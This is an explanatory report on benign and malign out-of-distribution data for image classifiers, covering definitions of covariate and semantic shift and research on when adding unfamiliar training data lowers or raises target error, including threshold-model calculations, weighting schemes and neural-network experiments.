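# Benign and malign out-of-distribution data: when unfamiliar data help a classifier and when they harm it

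## What are benign and malign out-of-distribution data?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its parameters until the average error on those examples is small. They usually assume that later inputs will resemble the examples, but the later inputs often differ, for instance when a lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a different scanner, or a user uploads a picture of something the developers didn't plan for. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and one line of research divides them into benign and malign kinds.

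Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of animals into dogs, cats, horses and cows. Pencil sketches of the same animals are benign out-of-distribution data because only the manner of depiction is new. The classifier may mislabel a sketch of a dog, but one of its classes is correct. A wildlife camera's photograph of a fox looks much like the training photographs in light, sharpness and background, but it is malign because the classifier has no class for foxes. A classifier that cannot abstain will give it a wrong label.

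Whether benign data help a classifier and malign data harm it, as the terms suggest, is an empirical question. The effect may also depend on the amount of unfamiliar data, the training method and the weight of each example in training. To ask the question, we need definitions that describe the data without assuming their effect.

### Distributions and how they shift

Let X be an input, such as a picture, and Y its class. A distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each pairing of picture and class. It is the product of P(X), the probability of each picture, and P(Y | X), the probability of each class given the picture. In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution P that the classifier should learn, normally the one that produced its labelled training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other distribution, Q(X, Y) ≠ P(X, Y).

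Training a classifier to minimize average error relies heavily on P and Q being the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that when they are, the average error on a large enough training set is close to the expected error on new data, so lowering the first lowers the second. This reasoning no longer holds when Q differs from P. The classifier may still do well, but the training procedure doesn't ensure it.

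In a covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and class stays the same:

Q(X) ≠ P(X), Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X).

The sketches are an example of covariate shift, since a drawn dog is still a dog. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, include stylised renderings of known objects in this category. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. They attribute such shifts to blurred cameras, heavier rain or fog than the designers expected, unbalanced sampling, and changes of location, as when an owner ships a car designed for American roads to Britain.

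A classifier's accuracy can change even when the relation between inputs and labels does not. Gabetni and colleagues point out that the best possible classifier is in theory the same before and after a covariate shift, but the trained classifier may be biased because its training data no longer reflect the inputs it gets. Pencil sketches are an extreme case because they lie outside the range of the training photographs, so training did not determine how the classifier should treat a pencil line. Classifiers also learn incidental features. In an illustration by Tamang and colleagues, the training picture shows a dog in front of grass, and the test picture shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. A classifier that relies on the grass will fail on the test picture.

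Semantic shift is the more troublesome term, because authors define it in conflicting ways. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in the widely used survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as a change in the distribution of classes, Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), as do Gabetni and colleagues. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in the relation between inputs and labels, Q(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X), whether or not the inputs change too. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, use the same inequality but require P(X) to stay fixed. Hodge and colleagues use semantic shift as an umbrella term for label shift, where P(Y) changes but each class looks the same as before, and concept shift, where the same inputs receive different labels.

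These definitions disagree on ordinary cases. Suppose dogs make up a quarter of the training pictures and nine tenths of the pictures in use. Read literally, the first definition counts this as a semantic shift, even though no new animal has appeared. If the developers instead move the boundary between two classes and relabel some old pictures, the second definition applies, again without a new animal. The third definition requires P(X) to stay fixed, so it covers the relabelling but not the fox example, because the training set contained no photographs of foxes.

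The papers' examples agree better than their formulas do. Tamang and colleagues describe a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats, and Wang and colleagues describe a bicycle encountered by a driving system trained to recognise cars. Both examples fit *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025), which describes semantic shift as the appearance of classes that training did not include. This report uses the term in that sense, with one change. In some settings the unknown classes do appear during training, among the unlabelled pictures, so here a class counts as unknown if it is absent from the *labelled* training data.

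Researchers also use "OOD" in different ways. According to Yang and colleagues, in most work on detecting OOD data, "distribution" means "distribution of labels", so a sketch of a dog is not OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) therefore classes such pictures as covariate-shifted ID data. This report uses "OOD" for both kinds of shift, because otherwise "benign OOD data" would be a contradiction.

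### Content and style

The pair benign and malign comes from Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing Out-Of-Distribution Examples via Augmenting Content and Style*, who propose a training method by the name of HOOD. They treat every picture as the product of two hidden causes. Content, C, fixes the class. Style, S, is everything else about how the picture looks: its lighting, its blur, its medium. The class label Y depends only on content, and a second label D, which names the domain (photograph or sketch, for instance), depends only on style:

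P(Y, D | C, S) = P(Y | C) · P(D | S).

Huang and colleagues define benign OOD data as data with familiar content in a new style, and malign OOD data as data with unknown content in a familiar style. They also count artificially altered training pictures as OOD data, so a training photograph of a dog that a developer has recoloured with software is benign OOD data.

Their scheme also assumes that content and style vary independently, which is not quite true in real collections. Horses tend to appear in fields and cats on sofas, so a classifier can use the field as a cue for the horse. Huang and colleagues recognise the problem, and much of HOOD is designed to estimate content and style separately despite it.

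Wang and colleagues arrive at nearly the same division, but they start by describing a picture as a set of attributes, which can be simple, like colour, or more abstract, like the shape of a bird's beak. Semantic attributes determine the category, while covariate attributes can vary without changing it. A semantic shift changes the distribution of semantic attributes, and a covariate shift changes the distribution of covariate attributes. The two shifts can happen separately or together.

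The line between content and style depends on the list of classes. For a program that sorts artworks by medium, the difference between a photograph and a pencil drawing is content. Yang and colleagues make a similar point with a hot dog detector, which should treat French and American hot dogs as the same class. If the training data contain no poodles, a poodle is a new look of a familiar class for the animal classifier, but it belongs to an unknown class for a program that sorts dogs by breed. Whether a picture is benign or malign therefore depends on the set of labels, and in borderline cases it can depend on how fine-grained those labels are.

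Researchers call data from unknown classes near-OOD when those classes closely resemble the known ones, and far-OOD when they are plainly different. For the animal classifier, a fox is near-OOD and a lorry is far-OOD. Gabetni and colleagues note that near-OOD data are generally harder to detect because they overlap more with the training classes. They also apply both terms to covariate shift, where a faintly blurred photograph would be a near shift and a pencil sketch a far one. They add that the distinction reflects difficulty more than any strict measure of distance.

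### Learning from unlabelled data

Unfamiliar data matter both when they enter a classifier's training set and when the classifier is in use. Most get into the training set without labels, because raw pictures are cheaper than labelled ones. Two families of methods use unlabelled pictures.

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Its basic form assumes that both sets contain the same classes. A common technique is pseudo-labelling, in which the partly trained model assigns a class to an unlabelled picture and training then treats that class as correct. Many methods use a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. A correct pseudo-label adds a training example that nobody had to label, but a wrong one trains the classifier on its own mistake. Every pseudo-label for a fox is wrong, because foxes are not among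 the animal classifier's classes.

Domain adaptation uses labelled data from a source distribution and data, usually unlabelled, from a target distribution to do well on the target. For the animal classifier, this would mean using labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches to classify sketches accurately. Yang and colleagues describe the standard setting as one with covariate shift but no semantic shift, so every sketch shows one of the known animals. Domain generalisation has the same aim but no access to target data.

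"Open-set" means that the labelled and unlabelled data need not share the same classes. In open-set semi-supervised learning, the unlabelled pictures include unknown classes, while the known classes look the same in both sets. In one set-up, Huang and colleagues take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, use labels only for the six animal classes, and draw the unlabelled pictures from all ten, including vehicles. In open-set domain adaptation, the style changes too. The unlabelled sketches show foxes as well as dogs and cats, and the system should name the dogs and cats and reject the foxes as unknown.

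OOD detection takes place while the classifier is in use. The system gives each input a score, such as the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer, and flags the input as unknown when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Researchers commonly grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. AUROC does not measure whether the classifier names the known animals correctly, and Yang and colleagues insist that a detector should not improve its performance by reducing accuracy on ID data.

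The table sorts pictures by content and style and shows where the unlabelled pictures in each task fall. In all three tasks, the labelled pictures belong in the upper left cell.

| | Familiar style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar content** | ID data (a photograph of a dog): OOD detection, open-set semi-supervised learning | Benign OOD data (a sketch of a dog): open-set domain adaptation |
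| **New content** | Malign OOD data (a photograph of a fox): OOD detection, open-set semi-supervised learning | Malign OOD data (a sketch of a fox): OOD detection, open-set domain adaptation |

Data are malign if their class is unknown, and their style is often, but not always, familiar. In their short definition, Huang and colleagues describe malign data as having a familiar style, which would exclude the sketch of a fox in the lower right cell. But in discussing open-set domain adaptation, they also call target data malign if both the classes and the distribution differ from those of the labelled data, which would include the sketch.

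Much of the research on detection also falls in that cell, partly by habit. Experimenters tend to take one dataset as ID and an unrelated one as OOD, such as CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. Researchers in the related field of open-set recognition instead hold back some classes of a single dataset, for instance training on six handwritten digits and testing on the other four. *Open-world machine learning* (2024) notes that the unknown classes in the first design are usually further from the known ones. The first design also changes the style along with the class, so a detector can succeed by detecting the change in style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that current detectors rely so heavily on covariate shift that they easily mistake familiar classes in a new style for unknown ones. High detection scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that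 a system can tell benign data from malign data.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to separate semantic shift from covariate shift. For semantic shift, they use categories from a larger version of ImageNet that are not among the standard thousand. For covariate shift, they use three datasets. ImageNet-C contains the original photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The separation still depends on how the datasets were constructed, and Wang and colleagues warn that small collections with no explicit taxonomy, such as CIFAR, are a poor basis for deciding what counts as a new class.

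Wild data are the unlabelled inputs that a deployed system collects, a mix of ID, benign and malign data in unknown proportions. Yang and colleagues point out that they cost almost nothing, since any classifier in use gathers them. They also match the conditions of use better than data assembled in advance. How an engineer should handle a given input depends on which kind it is. Jaziri and colleagues observe that some shifts are a reason to discard the data, while others are an opportunity to adapt the model.

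### Kind and effect

Malign data differ from poisoned data, which are training examples that an attacker has planted or altered so that the model will fail. Malign data can arise without an attacker, as when the fox walked past the camera. An attacker can also produce benign data. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier err, and both Yang and colleagues and Jaziri and colleagues list such pictures under covariate shift. A photograph of a dog with adversarial noise still shows a dog, so it counts as benign OOD data despite the attacker's intent.

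A second use of "benign" is older and is likely to cause more confusion. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, separate malignant shifts, which damage a model's predictive performance, from benign ones, which barely affect it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turn this into a formula. Write R_P(f) for the expected loss of a model f on the original distribution, R_Q(f) for its expected loss on the new one, and ε for a tolerance that the user picks. A shift is benign when

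R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ε,

and harmful otherwise. Their concern is when to raise an alarm about a deployed model, and for that purpose they consider the line between harmful and benign more important than the line between types of shift. One of their illustrations has two well-separated classes, the share of one falling from 70 to 30 per cent. That is a substantial shift, but a model that separated the classes well before will go on doing so, and nobody needs to be woken up.

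Whether a shift is benign in this second sense depends on the shift, the model and the tolerance, whereas the first sense depends on the data and the list of classes. Suppose the animal classifier errs on 8 per cent of daytime photographs and 14 per cent of night-time ones. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the change to night is benign in the sense of Podkopaev and Ramdas. With a tolerance of five it is harmful, though a better-trained model might make it benign again. In the sense of Huang and colleagues, the night-time photographs of dogs are benign in all these cases, because they show dogs. Later work on monitoring also defines harmful shifts by their effects. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful when it degrades performance excessively.

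Huang and colleagues blur the two senses a little. They introduce benign data as data that can improve learning and malign data as data that can damage it. But they also say that benign data can mislead a model that doesn't use them properly, and HOOD trains on artificial malign data, as examples of unknown data, to get better at rejecting real malign data.

From here on, "benign" and "malign" describe only the kind of data. "Helpful" and "harmful" describe the effect, which is a rise or fall in accuracy on the target distribution, the one on which someone wants the classifier to do well. The baseline for that rise or fall depends on when the data appear. For data added during training or adaptation, it is the accuracy that the same procedure achieves without them. For data that arrive once the classifier is in use, it is the accuracy in the unshifted case. The same sketches can be harmful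 in use, if a classifier trained on photographs makes more mistakes on them, and helpful in training, if adding them raises its accuracy on further sketches. If adding them raises accuracy on sketches but lowers it on photographs, whether they are helpful or harmful depends on which of the two is the target.

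## Can the same extra data help in small amounts and hurt in large ones?

The simplest way for unfamiliar data to get into a training set is for a developer to add them, with labels. For example, a team that wants to classify photographs of dogs and cats might have a hundred labelled photographs and add labelled sketches, of which it has several thousand. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) found in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* that data from a single out-of-distribution source can lower the error on the target distribution (here, photographs) when there are few of them and raise it when there are many. Most people would instead expect the effect to depend on how much the sketches resemble photographs, with more sketches being better if they are similar enough and worse if they are not.

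They explain this as a trade-off between variance and bias. A classifier trained on few examples depends heavily on which examples the developers happened to collect, and statisticians call this dependence variance. Extra data reduce variance even if they differ somewhat from the target data. But they also pull the classifier towards an answer that fits them rather than the target, and this systematic error is bias. A few OOD examples remove some variance and add very little bias. Once they far outnumber the target examples, there is little variance left to remove, and the bias dominates.

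### A classifier with one threshold

De Silva and colleagues prove that the same extra data can help in small amounts and hurt in large ones, using a classifier that learns a single threshold. Each input is one number. In the target distribution, the two classes are equally common and follow bell curves with standard deviation σ, centered at −μ for class 0 and μ for class 1. The OOD examples come from the same two curves shifted by Δ. For example, the target data could be the weights of cats and dogs, and the OOD data could be weights from a second scale with its zero set wrong.

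The learner has n target examples and m OOD examples. All have correct class labels, but none are marked as target or OOD. The learner computes the average of each class, sets its threshold halfway between the two averages, and assigns inputs above the threshold to class 1. The best threshold for the target is 0.

These OOD data are benign because the classes are familiar and only the measurement is off, but they are not a covariate shift in the strict sense. A reading between 0 and Δ is more likely to belong to class 1 on the first scale and to class 0 on the second, so the relation between input and label also changes, which causes the bias.

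The fitted threshold varies from one training set to the next, with mean mΔ/(n+m) and variance σ²/(n+m). Its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the best threshold, is the squared bias plus the variance:

MSE = (mΔ/(n+m))² + σ²/(n+m).

Let r = m/(n+m) be the share of OOD examples in the training set. The formula then becomes

MSE = r²Δ² + (1 − r)σ²/n.

Adding OOD data reduces variance in proportion to r and adds squared bias in proportion to r², so the reduction is larger when r is small. The error is lowest at r = σ²/(2nΔ²). At twice that share, r = σ²/(nΔ²), the error is the same as with no OOD data, and any more OOD data raise it above that level. These formulas and the rounded figures in the table are this report's own calculations, using values that De Silva and colleagues plot (n = 100, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.8).

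| OOD examples (m) | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 45 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.68 | 0.09 | 2.77 |

Eighteen OOD examples reduce the error by 8 per cent, but with about 45 it returns to its level without OOD data. As the number of OOD examples grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1.8 and the mean squared error approaches 3.24. The error changes little near its minimum. For Δ = 1.6, De Silva and colleagues mark the minimum at 28 OOD examples and the closed form gives 24, but the mean squared errors at these two points differ by less than 0.002.

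Whether OOD data can do net harm depends on how Δ compares with σ/√n, the typical error of a threshold fitted to the target data alone. In the example σ/√n is 1. If Δ is smaller than that, no amount of OOD data makes the threshold worse than it would be without them. If Δ is larger, OOD data do net harm once they exceed a break-even point, and beyond a Δ of about 10 even one OOD example does net harm. Collecting more target data lowers the break-even point. With 1,000 target examples instead of 100, it falls from 45 OOD examples to 32, and the largest possible gain shrinks from 8 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

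The effect on classification is tiny. De Silva and colleagues set μ to 5, so the two classes overlap heavily and even the best threshold misclassifies 30.85 per cent of inputs. By their formula, the fitted threshold misclassifies 30.94 per cent without OOD data, 30.93 per cent with 18 OOD examples and 30.97 per cent with 100. At best, the OOD data prevent about one error per 15,000 inputs. The example proves that the effect can occur, but it is too small here for a developer to notice.

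### The older theory and its advice

The standard theory of mixing two sources of data is older. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a learner who knows which examples come from the target and can weight the two sets differently. The learner picks the classifier h that minimises

α·ê_T(h) + (1 − α)·ê_O(h),

where ê_T and ê_O are its average errors on the target and OOD training examples. Setting α to 1 ignores the OOD data. Setting it to n/(n+m) treats every example alike.

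Ben-David and colleagues prove an upper limit on the target error of the resulting classifier ĥ. Apart from a correction for measuring the distance between the distributions on finite samples, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

e_T(ĥ) ≤ e_T(h*) + 4·√(α²/n + (1−α)²/m)·√(2d·log(2(n+m+1)) + 2·log(8/δ)) + 2(1−α)·A.

The first term on the right is the error of the best available classifier for the target. The second comes from chance variation in the sample. It shrinks as the data grow and increases with d, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available classifiers are. The third accounts for using data from the wrong distribution, and A measures how far apart the two distributions are for this set of classifiers. To calculate A, one finds the two classifiers whose rate of disagreement differs most between the distributions, takes that difference, and adds λ, the lowest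 total error that any single classifier achieves on both distributions together.

Minimising a simplified version of this limit gives the best weight. If n is at least d/A², then α* = 1. Otherwise

α* = n/(n+m) · (1 + m/√((d/A²)(n+m) − nm)).

If A is zero, the formula gives n/(n+m), so all examples count equally. As A grows, the target examples get more weight. With d/A² or more target examples, the OOD data get no weight, however many there are. For d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values chosen to resemble a real task, Ben-David and colleagues put that threshold at about 3,130 target examples. They also advise ignoring the OOD data when there are very few OOD examples, but this does not quite follow from the formula, because with fewer than d/A² target examples, α* approaches 1 as m shrinks but never reaches it.

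The real task was to sort Amazon product reviews into positive and negative. Clothing reviews were the target, and reviews of books, DVDs, kitchenware or electronics were the extra data. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers on word counts with different values of α. The limit was far too high to serve as an estimate of the error, but its curve had roughly the same shape as the error curve, and the α that minimised it also gave low error on test reviews. Error was higher when the extra reviews covered products less similar to clothing, and the best α rose with the number of target reviews.

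This theory doesn't predict De Silva's dip in error. A learner that can't tell which examples are OOD is in effect using α = n/(n+m). De Silva and colleagues calculated the limit for that case in the threshold example and compared it with the true error. The limit was far too high, and it didn't fall and rise where the true error did. The shapes of the two curves matched somewhat better when the shift was large.

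The formula shows why. With 100 target examples, no OOD data and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 2.2, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The third term includes λ, which is about 0.62 in this example even if Δ is zero, because the best threshold misclassifies 31 per cent of each distribution. The limit therefore penalises OOD data even when they are identical to the target data. This penalty is proportional to the OOD share r, while the squared bias of the real threshold is proportional to r², so the penalty doesn't reflect how little the first few OOD examples add to the squared bias. Although the limit holds for every pair of distributions, it may not indicate how the error changes for a particular pair.

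### Neural networks

De Silva and colleagues then looked for the dip in neural networks. They kept a small set of target pictures fixed, added growing numbers of labelled OOD pictures without marking them as OOD, and tested on target pictures only. Each larger set of OOD pictures contained the smaller ones. Most of the results are averages over ten runs.

Some of the OOD pictures were altered copies of images from CIFAR-10 or from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Others came from PACS and DomainNet, which show the same kinds of object in photographs, drawings and other styles. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, shrunk to the same size.

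| Target | OOD data | Target examples | As OOD data increase, target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and cats (CIFAR-10) | The same classes, rotated | 100 | falls for small angles; falls, then rises for large ones |
| Frogs and horses (CIFAR-10) | The same classes, blurred | 100 | falls for slight blur; falls, then rises for strong blur |
| Upright digits (MNIST) | Rotated digits | 100 | falls, then rises for large angles |
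| Photographs of dogs, elephants and horses (PACS) | Sketches of the same animals | 30 | falls, then rises |
| Photographs of birds and planes (DomainNet) | The same classes in other styles | 50 | shows similar falls and rises |
| All ten CIFAR-10 classes | ImageNet pictures of those classes (CINIC-10) | 100 | falls throughout |

All the OOD data in the table are benign, but some keep helping as more are added, while the benefit from others later shrinks or reverses. The size of the shift explains much of the difference. ImageNet photographs look much like CIFAR-10 photographs, and adding more of them kept reducing the error, though more slowly than adding the same number of CIFAR-10 photographs did.

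If the error falls and then rises as OOD data are added, it may still end up lower than it was without them, so the data need not have done harm as defined earlier. For example, one network did worse with 2,000 bird and cat pictures rotated by 60 or 135 degrees than with fewer rotated pictures, but that alone doesn't show that 2,000 were worse than none. Harm is clearer in a smaller network, which did worse with 5,000 pictures rotated by 135 degrees than with no rotated pictures.

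De Silva and colleagues also paired tasks with different classes. In one pairing, the target task was to tell birds from cats, and the OOD data were ships labelled as birds and trucks labelled as cats. This pairing is stranger than any in the table because the added pictures show unknown classes under known labels. With 50, 100 or 200 target pictures, the error still fell before it rose, although the curve for 50 was noisy. It isn't obvious why ships labelled as birds would help. Perhaps both tend to be pictured against sky or water, but De Silva and colleagues didn't test this.

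On rotated digits, and on a harder DomainNet task with 40 kinds of animal, the dip in error appeared when target examples were scarce and shrank or disappeared as they became plentiful. With larger target sets, De Silva and colleagues saw error rise from the first OOD examples onwards. They think the OOD examples then increased bias while removing little variance. The evidence from the 40-class task is thin because it rests on three runs. With only five photographs of each animal, the network got about 85 per cent wrong, while guessing would get 97.5 per cent wrong.

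Whether target examples are scarce depends on how difficult the task is. In a version of the threshold example with more overlap between the classes, the dip still appeared with 500 target examples. De Silva and colleagues expect a dip whenever the learner has too few target examples to get close to the lowest possible error.

However, a dip in error alone doesn't prove that the OOD data caused the later rise. De Silva and colleagues assume that more in-distribution data always reduce error, but this has known exceptions. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) describes "dipping", in which an ordinary learner's error reaches a minimum at some sample size and then rises as the sample grows. The proper control is to add the same number of target examples instead, as in the CINIC-10 experiment. In the rotation and blur experiments, the rise came only with larger shifts, which also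 points to the OOD data as the cause.

### Marked and unmarked data

Developers often don't know that a dataset contains OOD examples. If they collected it over years while the appearance of its classes changed, the share of OOD examples may have grown unnoticed from a helpful level to a harmful one. De Silva and colleagues therefore tested whether common techniques prevent the harm when nobody has marked the OOD examples. They used birds and cats as the target and ships and trucks as the OOD data.

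The first technique was augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored versions of the training pictures. Next they pre-trained the network on 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats before fine-tuning it on the mixture. Both techniques lowered the error overall, but it still rose as they added more OOD pictures. Finally, they retuned the training settings for each amount of OOD data, using a validation set of only target pictures, which wouldn't be available in practice, and the error still rose.

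The likely reason is that all three techniques leave the training objective unchanged. The network still minimises its average loss over all n + m examples, and when m is large, that average mostly measures performance on ships and trucks. Augmentation multiplies target and OOD pictures equally, so their proportions stay the same. Pre-training provides a better starting point, but fine-tuning then fits the network to the mixture. Better settings help the network minimise the same average, which is the wrong one for the target task. Augmentation and pre-training can also reduce the variance that a few OOD examples would otherwise remove, so those examples help less.

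If the OOD examples are identified, the learner can change how much they count in the average loss. De Silva and colleagues used the weighted loss of Ben-David and colleagues and searched for the α that gave the lowest error on target pictures. On pairs from PACS and CIFAR-10, the weighted networks still benefited from OOD data in amounts that had begun to harm the unweighted networks. Setting α to one half, so that the two sets count equally whatever their sizes, was enough on PACS, but the CIFAR-10 pairs also required augmentation. Augmentation therefore helped prevent the harm, but only when the OOD data had been identified.

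The best α was always close to 1 but never equal to it, which De Silva and colleagues take as a sign that OOD data always help when properly weighted. That inference is weak because their search excluded α = 1, the setting that ignores the OOD data. The error curves of the weighted networks are better evidence, although choosing the best of many weights will tend to do no worse than ignoring the OOD data.

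De Silva and colleagues found that the weights on the two losses made a difference in neural networks. Byrd and Lipton had argued in 2019 that the weights make no difference in a sufficiently large network, because it can fit every training example perfectly and bring both losses to zero. The weights may still matter because the loss used in training gets close to zero without reaching it.

De Silva and colleagues also had to change how they fed data to the network. Training proceeds in small batches, and with 100 target pictures among 5,100, a random batch of 128 contains two or three target pictures on average. The researchers instead filled a fixed share of each batch, half or three quarters, with target pictures, which reduced the error further.

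De Silva and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It requires the OOD examples to be marked as such and spare target examples for choosing α, and a team with a hundred photographs may have neither.

### Amounts and weights in later theory

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the threshold calculation to more general models. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, study maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. In this literature the extra data come from "sources". For large samples and a single parameter, their measure of error on the target is approximately

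½·[1/(n+m) + (m/(n+m))²·t].

Here t is the squared distance between the best parameters for the source and the target, times the information one example carries about the parameter. The bracket has the same form as the threshold's mean squared error. If nt is at most ½, the learner should use all the source data. Otherwise it should use n/(2nt − 1) source examples, or all of them if fewer are available. In the threshold example, t is Δ²/σ² = 0.0324, and the formula gives 18 OOD examples, as before.

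The derivation assumes that source and target parameters are close, and in a neural network t has to be estimated. Zhang, Fu and colleagues re-estimate it during training and adjust the amount taken from each source accordingly. They tested this on all 345 classes of DomainNet, with ten labelled target pictures per class and the other five styles as sources. The network, pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet, averaged 16.7 per cent accuracy with the target pictures alone, 54.3 per cent with all the source pictures added and 55.8 per cent with the calculated amounts. On Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, the figures were 45.2, 77.2 and 78.2 per cent.

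Adding the other styles helped far more than getting their amounts right. The added pictures showed the right classes, and with so few labelled pictures per class there was a lot of variance for them to reduce. Calculating the amounts may have been more useful for saving data and training time, since on DomainNet it used about 48 per cent fewer examples and 35 per cent less training time on average than taking everything. The closest this later work comes to repeating De Silva's experiment with birds and ships is another test by Zhang and colleagues, who divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks. Adding all the data from the other tasks could make the network worse at the target task than training on that task alone.

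A follow-up by much the same group, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, reaches what looks like the opposite advice: always use all the source data. The 2025 analysis gave every example the same weight, so the only way to limit bias was to leave examples out. In the new one, each source example has a weight w relative to a target example, and with one source the best weight is

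w = 1/(1 + t·m).

The weight falls as the source data become more distant or more numerous. Every additional example still reduces the variance, and the falling weight limits the bias, so there is no longer a reason to discard data. Zhang and colleagues report that with ten labelled target pictures per class, the weighted method beats strong alternatives by 1.3 percentage points on DomainNet and 1.4 on Office-Home.

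In the threshold example, the formula gives each of 100 OOD examples a weight of 0.24, again by this report's own arithmetic. The mean squared error is then 0.81, compared with 1.31 when all examples count equally and 1.00 with no OOD data. The 100 OOD examples reduce the error as much as about 24 additional target examples would, and an infinite supply would be equivalent to about 31. Proper weighting removes the harm in this example, but the distance between the distributions still limits the benefit. The benefit also depends on a good estimate of t, which is hard to make when target data are scarce. The method of Zhang, Chu and colleagues starts from a model trained on the target data alone and updates its estimate after each pass through the training data.

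Studies of linear models have found similar results. *When to Transfer* (2025) presents a method that chooses how many source examples to borrow, and tests it with 10,000 target and 10,000 source examples. With that much target data, borrowing reduced the prediction error only while the source data were less noisy than the target data, and the method stopped borrowing when the two were about equally noisy. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) uses "benign" in another sense, to describe overfitting that does no harm. In its simulations, which kept the total number of examples fixed, it was better to use fewer source examples and more target examples as the shift between the two grew.

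*Learning and Generalization with Mixture Data* (2025) gives a threshold for how different the distributions in a mixed dataset can be. Below it, a learner can ignore the mixing and still have an error of the same order as if all the data had come from one distribution. The threshold is proportional to a measure of how easily the model can fit random labels, which normally falls as the sample grows. A difference that is safe to ignore in a small dataset may therefore be too large to ignore in a bigger one, even if the proportions of the mixture stay the same.

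## When does data with familiar classes in a new style help?

Benign data should help a classifier for two reasons. First, a sketch of a dog has a correct label among the classifier's classes, so training on it doesn't teach a wrong answer. Second, sketches weaken accidental associations in the photographs, such as the one between dogs and grass. Sketches seldom include grass, so training on both styles favours features that work in both, such as the shape of the muzzle.

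The second reason holds only if the classes are spread evenly enough across the styles. Suppose a developer has 50 photographs of dogs and 50 of cats, and adds 90 sketches of dogs and 10 of cats. The sketches weaken one false clue but create a new one, because pencil lines now suggest a dog. If the developer had added 50 sketches of each animal, pencil lines would have carried no information about the class.

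### Distorted characters and corrupted photographs

Augmentation makes benign data from pictures that already have labels. It usually alters every class in the same way, so the new styles don't become clues to the class. Bengio, Bastien and colleagues (2011) compared deep networks, which have several layers, with shallow ones in *Deep Learners Benefit More from Out-of-Distribution Examples*. They expected the deep networks to gain more because intermediate layers can learn features that several related distributions share. The detailed error rates are in the group's earlier technical report, *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Bastien, Bengio and colleagues, 2010).

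The task was to recognise single characters in 62 classes, which covered the digits, capitals and small letters. The clean training set held about 650,000 handwritten characters. Two other sets each held about 82 million altered characters. Software changed the thickness, slant and shape of the characters in both sets, and added blur, scratches, background pictures and other noise in the second. The table gives the percentage of errors on clean handwriting.

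| Training data | Deep network, all classes | Shallow network, all classes | Deep network, digits | Shallow network, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.7 | 24.2 | 2.7 | 3.45 |
| Distorted | 17.1 | 23.0 | 1.4 | 3.85 |
| Distorted and noisy | 18.7 | 24.3 | 1.7 | 4.85 |

The deep network trained on distorted characters made slightly fewer errors than the people the researchers paid to read the same characters, who got 18.2 per cent wrong. Even people often make errors because a lone vertical stroke can be a 1 or a small l.

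On digits, training on the distorted characters roughly halved the deep network's errors but increased the shallow network's. The new style may not account for all of the deep network's gain. The altered sets were about 126 times the size of the clean one, and 60 per cent of their characters came from fonts, scanned print and captchas instead of the handwriting collection. The deep network also had an extra stage of training without labels, in which each layer learned to reconstruct corrupted inputs. Bastien and colleagues suspect that both this stage and the network's depth contributed to the gain.

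Heavy augmentation can lower accuracy on photographs, even in a deep network. In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity to pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They then trained a network to give the corrupted pictures their original labels. It was less accurate on clean pictures than a network trained with only cropping and mirroring, but better at detecting unknown classes.

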